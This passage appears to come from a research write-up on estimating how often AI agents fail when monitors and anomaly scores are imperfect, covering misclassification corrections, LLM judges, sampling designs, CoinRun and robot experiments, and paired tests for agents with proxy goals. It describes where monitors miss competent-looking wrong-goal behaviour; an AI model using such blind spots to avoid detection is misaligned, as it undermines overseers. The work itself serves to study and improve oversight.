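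If the corrected rate is negative, the usual response is to report zero, as Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do in *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors*. This is reasonable for a single survey, but it makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises the negative estimates to zero without lowering any others. In one of their simulations, which drew samples of ten people from a population where 10% had the disease, the average estimate was 13.7%.

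The false-alarm rate can also change between calibration and testing. Suppose evaluators measure α at 1% on one version of an agent, and the next version jumps slightly earlier, which raises the rate to 1.05%. If the new version never fails, the correction still gives an estimated failure rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

### When recall is unknown

Evaluators worried about a goal that nobody anticipated have no failures to measure recall on, so they have to assume a value. The table shows how the corrected failure rate depends on that value when q is 1.02% and α is 1%.

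| Assumed recall | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020% |
| 90% | 0.022% |
| 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 1.2% | 10% |
| 1.02% | 100% |

All of these are consistent with the measured alarm rate. If q and α are exact, the excess over α sets a lower limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate, but no upper limit. When r equals α, a failing run is no more likely to set off an alarm than any other run, so q equals α whatever p is, and the correction divides zero by zero.

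A low alarm rate doesn't show that failures are rare either, unless recall r has a known minimum. Since q is at least rp, p can't exceed q/r. If the alarm rate is 10⁻⁵ and recall is at least 90%, p is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If recall could be as low as 0.1%, the limit is 1%, and if it could be zero, there is no limit.

Recall can also be lower than the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example that used the agent's own training runs as the reference, a threshold of 12 flagged every run that fetched a displaced coin and none that ignored one. Recall for missed coins is therefore zero, and each additional failure slightly reduces the alarm rate. Evaluators who assumed a recall of 90% would calculate a slightly negative failure rate and report zero failures.

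### Correcting automated judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the correction and a way to allocate labelled examples that shortens the interval. When failures are rare, nearly all the labelled examples should go towards measuring α. For the rates used above, the variance formula implies about 3,300 clean runs for each known failure, if both take the same effort to collect.

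*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a correction for failure rates that requires the judge's measured recall to be higher than its false-alarm rate. Evaluators using an anomaly score would need known failures even to check that condition.

Small labelled sets may be adequate for common conditions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs as similar or not similar. The researchers calibrated it on 164 pairs, where it found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94. Their confidence intervals include the sampling error in both rates, but they assumed the rates were constant across all pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, which is too wide a range for estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴.

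*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the error rates aren't constant. It measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which equals r − α, the denominator of the correction. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another.

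Fiedler found that using one model's calibration to correct the results for both models could reverse a comparison, making the better model appear worse with high confidence. In a simulation, when the two models' J differed enough, the corrected estimates were more biased than the raw judgements. The same error can occur with anomaly scores if evaluators measure recall on one agent's failures and apply it to an agent that fails differently.

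### The ordering agent

Evaluators may also find no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. After each test conversation, a language model graded the transcript, and an automatic check decided whether the conversation passed. The check flagged none of 100 conversations. An analyst who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

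The correction can't recover the defect rate from this result. With q at zero, the numerator is −α, so the estimate is zero or negative for any recall above α. With no alarms in 100 conversations, the alarm rate is probably below about 4%, but we can't infer anything about the defect rate from this.

The language model had detected many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the customer's cart, but the model could only grade intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The check ignored these grades and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or violated a fixed rule. The zero therefore resulted from how the developers had connected the system and doesn't measure how well language models recognise defects.

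The study is a preprint by a company about its own product. It covers one agent and one customer, and the test program was designed to generate many conversations of the kinds the check handles badly. The 23 defects rest on one person's judgement. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, but warn that this is only illustrative. They hadn't measured the false-alarm rate, and they calculated recall from recurring patterns of defects instead of individual ones.

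### Reviewing the runs that raised no alarm

To estimate how many failures a score misses, evaluators can review a random sample of unflagged runs. If they find no failures in n reviews, the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged runs that fail is about 3/n, as it is for n simulated runs without a failure. A bound of 10⁻⁴ requires 30,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

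The anomaly score hardly reduces the number of reviews needed. If 99% of runs set off no alarm, reviewing 30,000 runs chosen without the score would give almost the same bound. That bound may also be too loose to show that recall is high. Suppose reviewers have found that flagged failures occur in 9 × 10⁻⁵ of all runs. If missed failures could occur in up to another 10⁻⁴, recall could be as low as 47%. To show that recall is at least 90%, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 unflagged runs without finding a failure.

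All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a failure when they see one. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Their field experiment used a medical crowdsourcing platform where 20% of the unlabelled images were positive. They varied the proportion of positives among the practice images that gave workers feedback, and they recommend adjusting it to reduce misses. Reviewers of agent runs would be looking for something thousands of times rarer. If they noticed only half of the failures, the bound would double to 6/n.

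Disagreement between reviewers gives some idea of how much they miss. In the ordering-agent study, two people independently labelled 80 conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8 of these. An agent with a wrong goal could be harder to judge, because its run may look competent and the reviewer may not know what the designers wanted.

### Choosing which runs to review

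Evaluators who can recognise failures don't have to choose runs at random. One alternative is to divide the runs into bands by score, review some from each band and weight the results by the bands' sizes. If band b contains a share W_b of all runs and reviewers find a failure rate f_b in their sample from it, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_b f_b.

The estimate is right on average whatever the recall, as long as the lowest band is included. The score affects only how many reviews the estimate needs.

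With the same rates as before and two bands, alarms and everything else, the most efficient plan assigns about 23% of the reviews to alarms, although alarms are only 1% of runs. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 168,000 reviews, compared with a million for random sampling. Most reviews still go to unflagged runs, because the few failures there contribute most of the uncertainty. If recall is only 10%, the plan needs almost as many reviews as random sampling.

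Prediction-powered inference also combines a large number of automatic judgements with a smaller number of human ones. Reviewers check m runs chosen at random, and the estimate is the alarm rate over all runs minus the average error in the reviewed ones:

p̂ = q̂ − (1/m) Σ (alarmⱼ − failureⱼ).

Here each term equals 1 or 0 according to whether run j set off an alarm or failed. Evaluators don't need to know r or α, since the reviewed runs measure the net effect of both kinds of error. But this example has about 100 false alarms for every failure, so the correction varies much more than a simple count of failures would.

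Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction and with a tuned version called PPI++. The tuned estimate starts from the failure rate f̄ among the reviewed runs and makes an adjustment:

p̂ = f̄ + λ(q̂ − q̄),

where q̄ is the alarm rate among the reviewed runs. If they happen to include too few alarms, the adjustment raises the estimate slightly. The best λ depends on how well alarms predict failures, and in this example it is only 0.009, so the method almost ignores the alarms.

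The table gives the number of reviews needed for a relative error of 10% when the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ and the false-alarm rate is 1%, assuming that simulation is free and reviewers make no mistakes. The numbers come from Chen and colleagues' variance formulas and the usual variance formula for score bands.

| Method | Recall 90% | Recall 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Review random runs and ignore the score | 1 million | 1 million |
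| Rogan–Gladen, measuring r and α on random runs | 125 million | 12 billion |
| Prediction-powered inference | 99 million | 100 million |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 0.99 million | 1 million |
| Two score bands | 0.17 million | 0.95 million |

The first two ways of using the score are far worse than ignoring it. PPI++ avoids this but reduces the number of reviews needed by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no judgements and large samples, no method can do better with the same randomly chosen reviews unless it makes further assumptions. The bands reduce the number further because they change which runs people review.

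PPI++ is much more useful when failures are common or false alarms are very rare. The fraction of reviews it saves is roughly recall multiplied by precision. With the same recall and false-alarm rate but a failure rate of 10%, it would save about 80% of the reviews. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, it could save as much if the false-alarm rate were 10⁻⁵, but a threshold that strict might also reduce recall.

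Instead of dividing runs into bands, evaluators can use each run's score to help set its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Each item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item could be chosen. Pinterest then corrects the estimate for these unequal chances. In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8.

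Relying too heavily on the score can undo the benefit. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, where 0.5% of items were violations, weighting by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself, because a few unlikely selections then heavily influenced the estimate.

A more serious problem appears when the score is confidently wrong about some failures. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested three methods that use a model's predictions to choose what to label, including one of their own. One dataset contained 142,404 card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time. Uniform sampling, with or without prediction-powered inference,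 reached 92%.

The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods rarely selected them. Wu and colleagues suspect that this made the problem worse, though with so few frauds, even uniform sampling would find only five or six. A sample without any of the 39 tends to give a fraud rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow.

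## Testing the score on agents known to pursue a wrong goal

Evaluators can measure how well a score detects a known wrong goal by running an agent that has that goal and checking for alarms. They can't do this for a goal that nobody has thought of. The earliest direct test appears to be a CoinRun experiment in which Trinh and colleagues used scores to decide when an agent that runs to the right should ask an expert for help. Most of the scores did worse than asking at random, and none did clearly better.

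### Asking for help in CoinRun

On each of the 1,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, a score measured how unfamiliar the situation was at every step. If the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that step. The average reward showed how often the agent got the coin.

The thresholds were percentiles of the agent's scores on its training levels. Any single threshold would have been arbitrary, so the researchers tried a range and compared scores that led to the same number of requests.

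Five of the scores measured the agent's uncertainty about what to do. They used the probability of the agent's preferred action, the probability of the action it actually took, the raw network output behind each of these, and the entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The agent collected more coins with any of these five scores than without help, and the results did not differ significantly among the five.

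When the researchers examined the runs, they found the agent asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin. They don't give a count, so it isn't clear how strong this pattern was.

Another of their results matters more for estimating failure rates. A threshold at the 20th percentile of the training values produced requests on very nearly 20% of steps in the test levels, and the same held for other percentiles. Moving the coin therefore hardly changed how often these scores set off an alarm. Evaluators who had calibrated a score to flag 5% of training steps would have seen about 5% on the test levels too, with no sign that the agent had started missing coins. (These are shares of steps, in runs where the expert was helping. A count of runs with a long series of alarms at the wall might have shown a difference.)

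Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a central point in a learned representation. They fitted one version to the images on screen and another to the agent's internal features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network. They expected a coin in the middle of a level to get a high score as soon as it appeared. The feature version was clearly better than the uncertainty scores, but the image version was only barely better.

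However, asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five uncertainty scores and did about as well as both versions of Deep SVDD.

Random requests have an advantage because some of them come early. Suppose the agent spends ten steps near the coin and asks for help on a random 20% of steps. The chance that the expert controls at least one of those ten steps is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the agent asks only at the wall, the expert controls none of those ten steps. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this advantage explains the result. The feature version of Deep SVDD also asked for help throughout the level, and they found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

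A score that does no better than random at getting help may still do better than random at detecting failures. For example, an alarm that goes off at the wall can still help to count missed coins. The uncertainty scores did worst in this experiment, but they might still be the most useful for estimating a failure rate. Testing this would require knowing what share of failing runs and what share of successful runs set off an alarm, but the experiment measured coins collected instead.

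### Whether the agent represents the coin

To see how much room there was for improvement, Trinh and colleagues trained two help policies on the test levels, which evaluators couldn't normally do. Each policy decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. One received the image on screen, and the other received the agent's internal features. Both collected far more coins than any other method, and more than the expert did alone.

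| Input to the help policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image on screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image-based policy had learned to look for the coin. The feature-based policy asked for help more often when there was no coin, and tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. This worked well even for a policy that couldn't locate the coin, because many of the coins in its training data were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no score computed from those features can depend on the coin's position.

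This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding by Langosco and colleagues that the coin's presence made no discernible difference to their agent's reward estimates. But the evidence is indirect. A help policy learns whatever increases its reward, and ledges may have been easier to learn from than a faint trace of the coin. Training a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is present would be a more direct test. The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues also missed fewer coins than an agent that couldn't see them would have, which is some evidence against complete blindness, but those agents were different from the one in the help experiment.

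Trinh and colleagues argue that PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, fails to capture parts of the world that aren't immediately relevant to reward. They also argue that a strategy for requesting help must be tailored to the training algorithm. However, they used PPO to train the image-based help policy too, and that policy did learn to look for the coin. The training levels seem a more likely cause of the failure than the algorithm. Running right always led to the coin on those levels, so the agent didn't need to learn what a coin looked like.

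Other proxy goals require the agent to recognise the objects involved. The maze agent that went for a yellow gem instead of a red line had to see the gem to reach it, and the agent that collected too many keys had to recognise both keys and chests. Scores based on these agents' features would probably include the information missing in CoinRun. The scores could still fail, because an agent that strongly prefers yellow objects may head for a yellow gem without any uncertainty.

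The CoinRun experiment therefore shows that several standard scores can fail on an agent with a proxy goal. It covered only one game and one kind of agent, so it can't show how common such failures are.

### The follow-up in 19 environments

Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger comparison, testing 23 methods of requesting help in 3 grid puzzles, 11 arcade-style games and 5 robot tasks (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*). No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and requesting help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them.

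Uncertainty scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD did better in the earlier experiment. Danesh and colleagues used the default settings for Deep SVDD. In the appendix, they also write that the agent asks for help when its anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the rule in the main text. This is probably a mistake in the description, but if the code worked that way, the comparison would be weak evidence about Deep SVDD.

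Danesh and colleagues also trained help policies on the test levels, as in the earlier experiment. Policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19 environments. They suggest that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn much about when it needs help that can be easily extracted. The weakness of internal features therefore doesn't seem limited to the case of the missing coin.

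The study is less informative about wrong goals. Its CoinRun test changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, so the agent probably fails because it lacks skill.

The way Danesh and colleagues chose their thresholds has a similar limitation. They could not use the real test levels, so they simulated the test on the training levels. A weakened agent, which had received less training, asked the fully trained agent for help, and they kept the threshold that worked best. This was a good substitute for the real test conditions in most environments, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. The weakened agent was also trained for the same goal as the full agent and is only worse at pursuing it. Choosing a threshold this way therefore favours scores that detect incompetence, and an agent with a proxy goal may be competent.

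### Erratic failures and confident failures

Robots also fail in both clumsy and competent-looking ways, and the difference affects which detectors work. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2024) distinguishes erratic failures from failures to make progress. In an erratic failure, the robot's plans conflict from one moment to the next, such as when it keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a failure to make progress, the plans are consistent but don't accomplish the task. The robot may stall, drift away or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

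Agia and colleagues built a detector for each kind. The first is STAC, the score for inconsistent plans that Xu and colleagues later tested with a time-varying threshold. Their robots plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans overlap. STAC samples many plans at each point, measures how far apart the two sets are where they overlap, and adds up these distances over the run:

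η = Σᵢ D(planᵢ, planᵢ₊₁).

The method raises an alarm when η exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. The score compares sets of plans instead of single plans, so it doesn't rise just because there is more than one good way to do the task.

The second detector gives a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model then judges whether the robot is failing.

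In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. Changing the size and proportions of the objects reduced the robots' success rate from 91% to 41%. Most of the failures were erratic. The table compares the two detectors with three embedding scores, which measure how different the robots' observations are from those in successful runs.

| Detector | False alarms, original boxes | False alarms, changed boxes | Failures detected, changed boxes |
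|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |
| Video monitor | 11% | 5% | 69% |
| STAC and video monitor | 14% | 10% | 100% |
| Embedding scores | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |

With the changed boxes, the embedding scores flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded. They would have looked perfect if tested only on the failed runs. In those runs, the score based on the robot policy's own image encoder raised an alarm after an average of 1.6 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for STAC. It was evidently responding to the unfamiliar box rather than to the robots' behaviour.

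The same kind of score did well in another task, where the robot had to push an object into position. Agia and colleagues explain that unfamiliar states happened to coincide with failure in that task. A good result in one environment may therefore depend on a coincidence that doesn't hold in another.

In tests where the changed conditions mainly caused failures to make progress, STAC detected 44% of failures. Adding the video monitor raised this to 93% but also increased false alarms by 7%. On a real robot that had to push a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and the monitor detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

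A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is more like the confident failures. It keeps heading right, so a score for inconsistent plans would probably stay low. The video monitor might do better, but like the second filter in FIDeL, it depends on how someone described the task. Stalling and drifting are also easy to see on video, but an agent that clears every obstacle and reaches the wall may look competent. Agia and colleagues didn't design any of their tests around a proxy goal.

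### A paired test

The problem with the embedding scores was visible because Agia and colleagues had both successful and failed runs under the same changed conditions. Evaluators worried about a wrong goal can make a similar comparison by training one agent to pursue the intended goal and another to pursue a proxy, making sure that both are equally competent, and running both on the same shifted levels. If the score detects the wrong goal, the proxy-trained agent should set off more alarms.

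The two agents should differ as little as possible apart from their goals, but this is hard to arrange. In CoinRun, one option is to train the coin-seeking agent with displaced coins in at least 2% of levels, which was enough to make a large difference for Langosco and colleagues, and to train the other agent with none. Only the coin-seeking agent would then be used to displaced coins, so its uncertainty score might be lower just because it had seen such levels before.

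Evaluators could instead train both agents on the same mixture of levels, rewarding one for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end, so that both have the same experience of displaced coins. But the second agent would then have been directly rewarded for running right, so its internal features may differ from those of an agent that acquired the goal by accident. Running the test both ways would show whether this affects the result.

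Before looking at any alarms, evaluators should check that the agents finish about the same share of ordinary levels, take about as long and die about as often. Otherwise a difference in alarms could reflect a difference in skill. Evaluators should also count how many displaced coins each agent collects, to confirm that it has the goal it is supposed to have. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on one goal object and then on another often continued to value features of the first. Retraining a right-running agent to collect coins might therefore produce a coin-seeker that still tends to go right.

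One agent of each kind isn't enough, because separately trained networks behave differently even when they pursue the same goal. If the alarm rates of two coin-seekers differ by 8 percentage points, a 6-point gap between a coin-seeker and a right-runner could come from training differences alone. With five agents of each kind, evaluators can check whether alarm rates differ more between goals than they usually do between agents with the same goal.

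The shifted levels have to put the two goals in conflict. The distinguishing levels defined by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are a useful starting point, but on some of them a right-runner might still collect the coin on its way to the wall. Evaluators should check that their two agents behave differently on the levels they choose. They should also run both agents on ordinary levels, where a difference in alarm rates would mean that the score was measuring something besides the response to a displaced coin.

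Evaluators need to fix the score and threshold in advance and use the same ones for both agents. This is straightforward for a score based on images or actions. If the score uses an agent's internal features, evaluators have to fit it to each agent separately, because the features of two networks aren't comparable. They can then set each agent's threshold so that both agents have the same alarm rate on their respective ordinary levels.

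A worthless score can appear to detect a wrong goal very well if pursuing that goal makes runs longer. Suppose a score is pure noise and sets off an alarm on 0.1% of steps. If the coin-seeker finishes in 150 steps, 14% of its runs will have at least one alarm. If the right-runner misses the coin and stands at the wall until step 1,000, 63% of such runs will have one. Evaluators should therefore compare the score with random alarms and with a timer that flags any run lasting longer than usual. A more complicated score is worth using only if it does better than both.

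Finally, evaluators should record when each alarm occurs relative to the decisive state, which in CoinRun might be the moment the coin comes within reach. Before then, the two agents should behave alike, so an early alarm is probably caused by the level rather than the agent's goal. An alarm at the coin could come early enough to stop the agent, unlike one at the wall.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators run a coin-seeking agent and a right-running agent on 1,000 ordinary levels and 1,000 levels with displaced coins.

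| | Ordinary levels | Displaced coins |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker: runs with an alarm | 5% | 40% |
| Right-runner: runs with an alarm | 5% | 40% |
| Coin-seeker: coins missed | 0% | 0% |
| Right-runner: coins missed | 0% | 50% |

The score detects the shift in levels rather than the agent's goal. The right-runner's alarm rate rose from 5% to 40% on the levels where it began to miss coins, but the coin-seeker's rate rose by the same amount even though it never missed a coin. Testing only the right-runner might have made the score look effective.

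Because both agents played the same levels, the evaluators can compare them level by level. Suppose that, out of 1,000 levels, both agents set off an alarm on 330, neither does on 530, only the coin-seeker does on 70, and only the right-runner does on another 70. Only the 140 levels where they differ contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference between the alarm rates is √140/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.3 points. Using different levels for each agent would give an interval of about ±4.3 points.

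Without the coin-seeker, the mistake would carry over into the estimated failure rate. Suppose the evaluators take the false-alarm rate of 5% from ordinary levels and assume a recall of 90%. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives

(0.40 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 41%.

The estimate is 41% for both agents, although the right-runner misses half of the displaced coins and the coin-seeker misses none. The right-runner's estimate is fairly close to its true failure rate, which would make the error harder to notice. With the 40% false-alarm rate measured on the coin-seeker, the numerator is zero, and the alarms provide no evidence that the right-runner fails at all.

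The next table gives another set of invented results for the levels with displaced coins. Both agents again set off alarms on 5% of ordinary levels.

| Coin-seeker | Right-runner | Where most first alarms occur | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Before the coin | The score responds to the unusual level |
| 5% | 40% | At the wall | The score responds to a result of the wrong goal |
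| 40% | 5% | At the coin | The score treats fetching a displaced coin as abnormal |
| 5% | 5% | No clear pattern | The score responds to neither the level nor the goal |

Two agents can also have equal alarm rates but behave differently. The coin-seeker might set off its alarms when it takes a coin in the middle of a level, and the right-runner when it reaches the wall. The timing of the alarms would then distinguish the two agents.

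The second row is the best result for counting failures, but it comes from a test in which every level had a displaced coin. If only one level in 50,000 has a displaced coin, the gap of 35 percentage points shrinks to 7 × 10⁻⁶ over all levels, because the gap can't exceed the share of runs that reach a decisive state.

The paired test takes fairly little work compared with an audit of unflagged runs. The evaluators know what counts as a failure here, so a program can check every run for a missed coin. Most of the work is in training the agents.

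### Proxy goals kept out of the design

A score can pass the CoinRun test because its designers knew about the coin. After a poor first result, they might add the coin's position as a feature or give more weight to time spent at the wall. The score would then do better on CoinRun, but it might be no better at detecting any other goal. Evaluators should therefore design the score using agents with some proxy goals and test the final version on agents with others.

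Langosco and colleagues trained several agents that could be used to test the score. Instead of the intended goals, these agents learned to run right, to go to the corner of a maze, to follow a colour and to collect keys they didn't need. A score designed around the first two agents would have to work on the last two without further changes.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* offers a much larger set, with 298 agents trained to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Each agent then faced 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 runs for each pair. In an analysis of 108 of the agents, the choices were fairly coherent. Each object received a number representing how much the agent valued it, and the probability of choosing object A over object B was

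P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)),

where v_A and v_B are the two values. Values fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Evaluators could use these preferences to find pairs of agents that want different things. They could then design a score using agents that disagree about colour and test it on agents that disagree about shape.

The two studies also suggest that it is hard to guess which proxy an agent will learn. The maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues usually chose an object of the right colour over one of the right shape, but in the newer mazes, shape generally had more influence than colour. Evaluators who pick test goals by intuition could easily leave out the one that training produces.

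The number of test goals also limits what a good result can show. If a score detects all of k goals drawn at random from a population, the 95% lower bound on the share of that population it can detect is 0.05^(1/k). This is 37% for three goals and 74% for ten. But evaluators can't sample at random from all the goals training might produce. They can only build agents with goals they have thought of, and a score may work better on those than on the rest.
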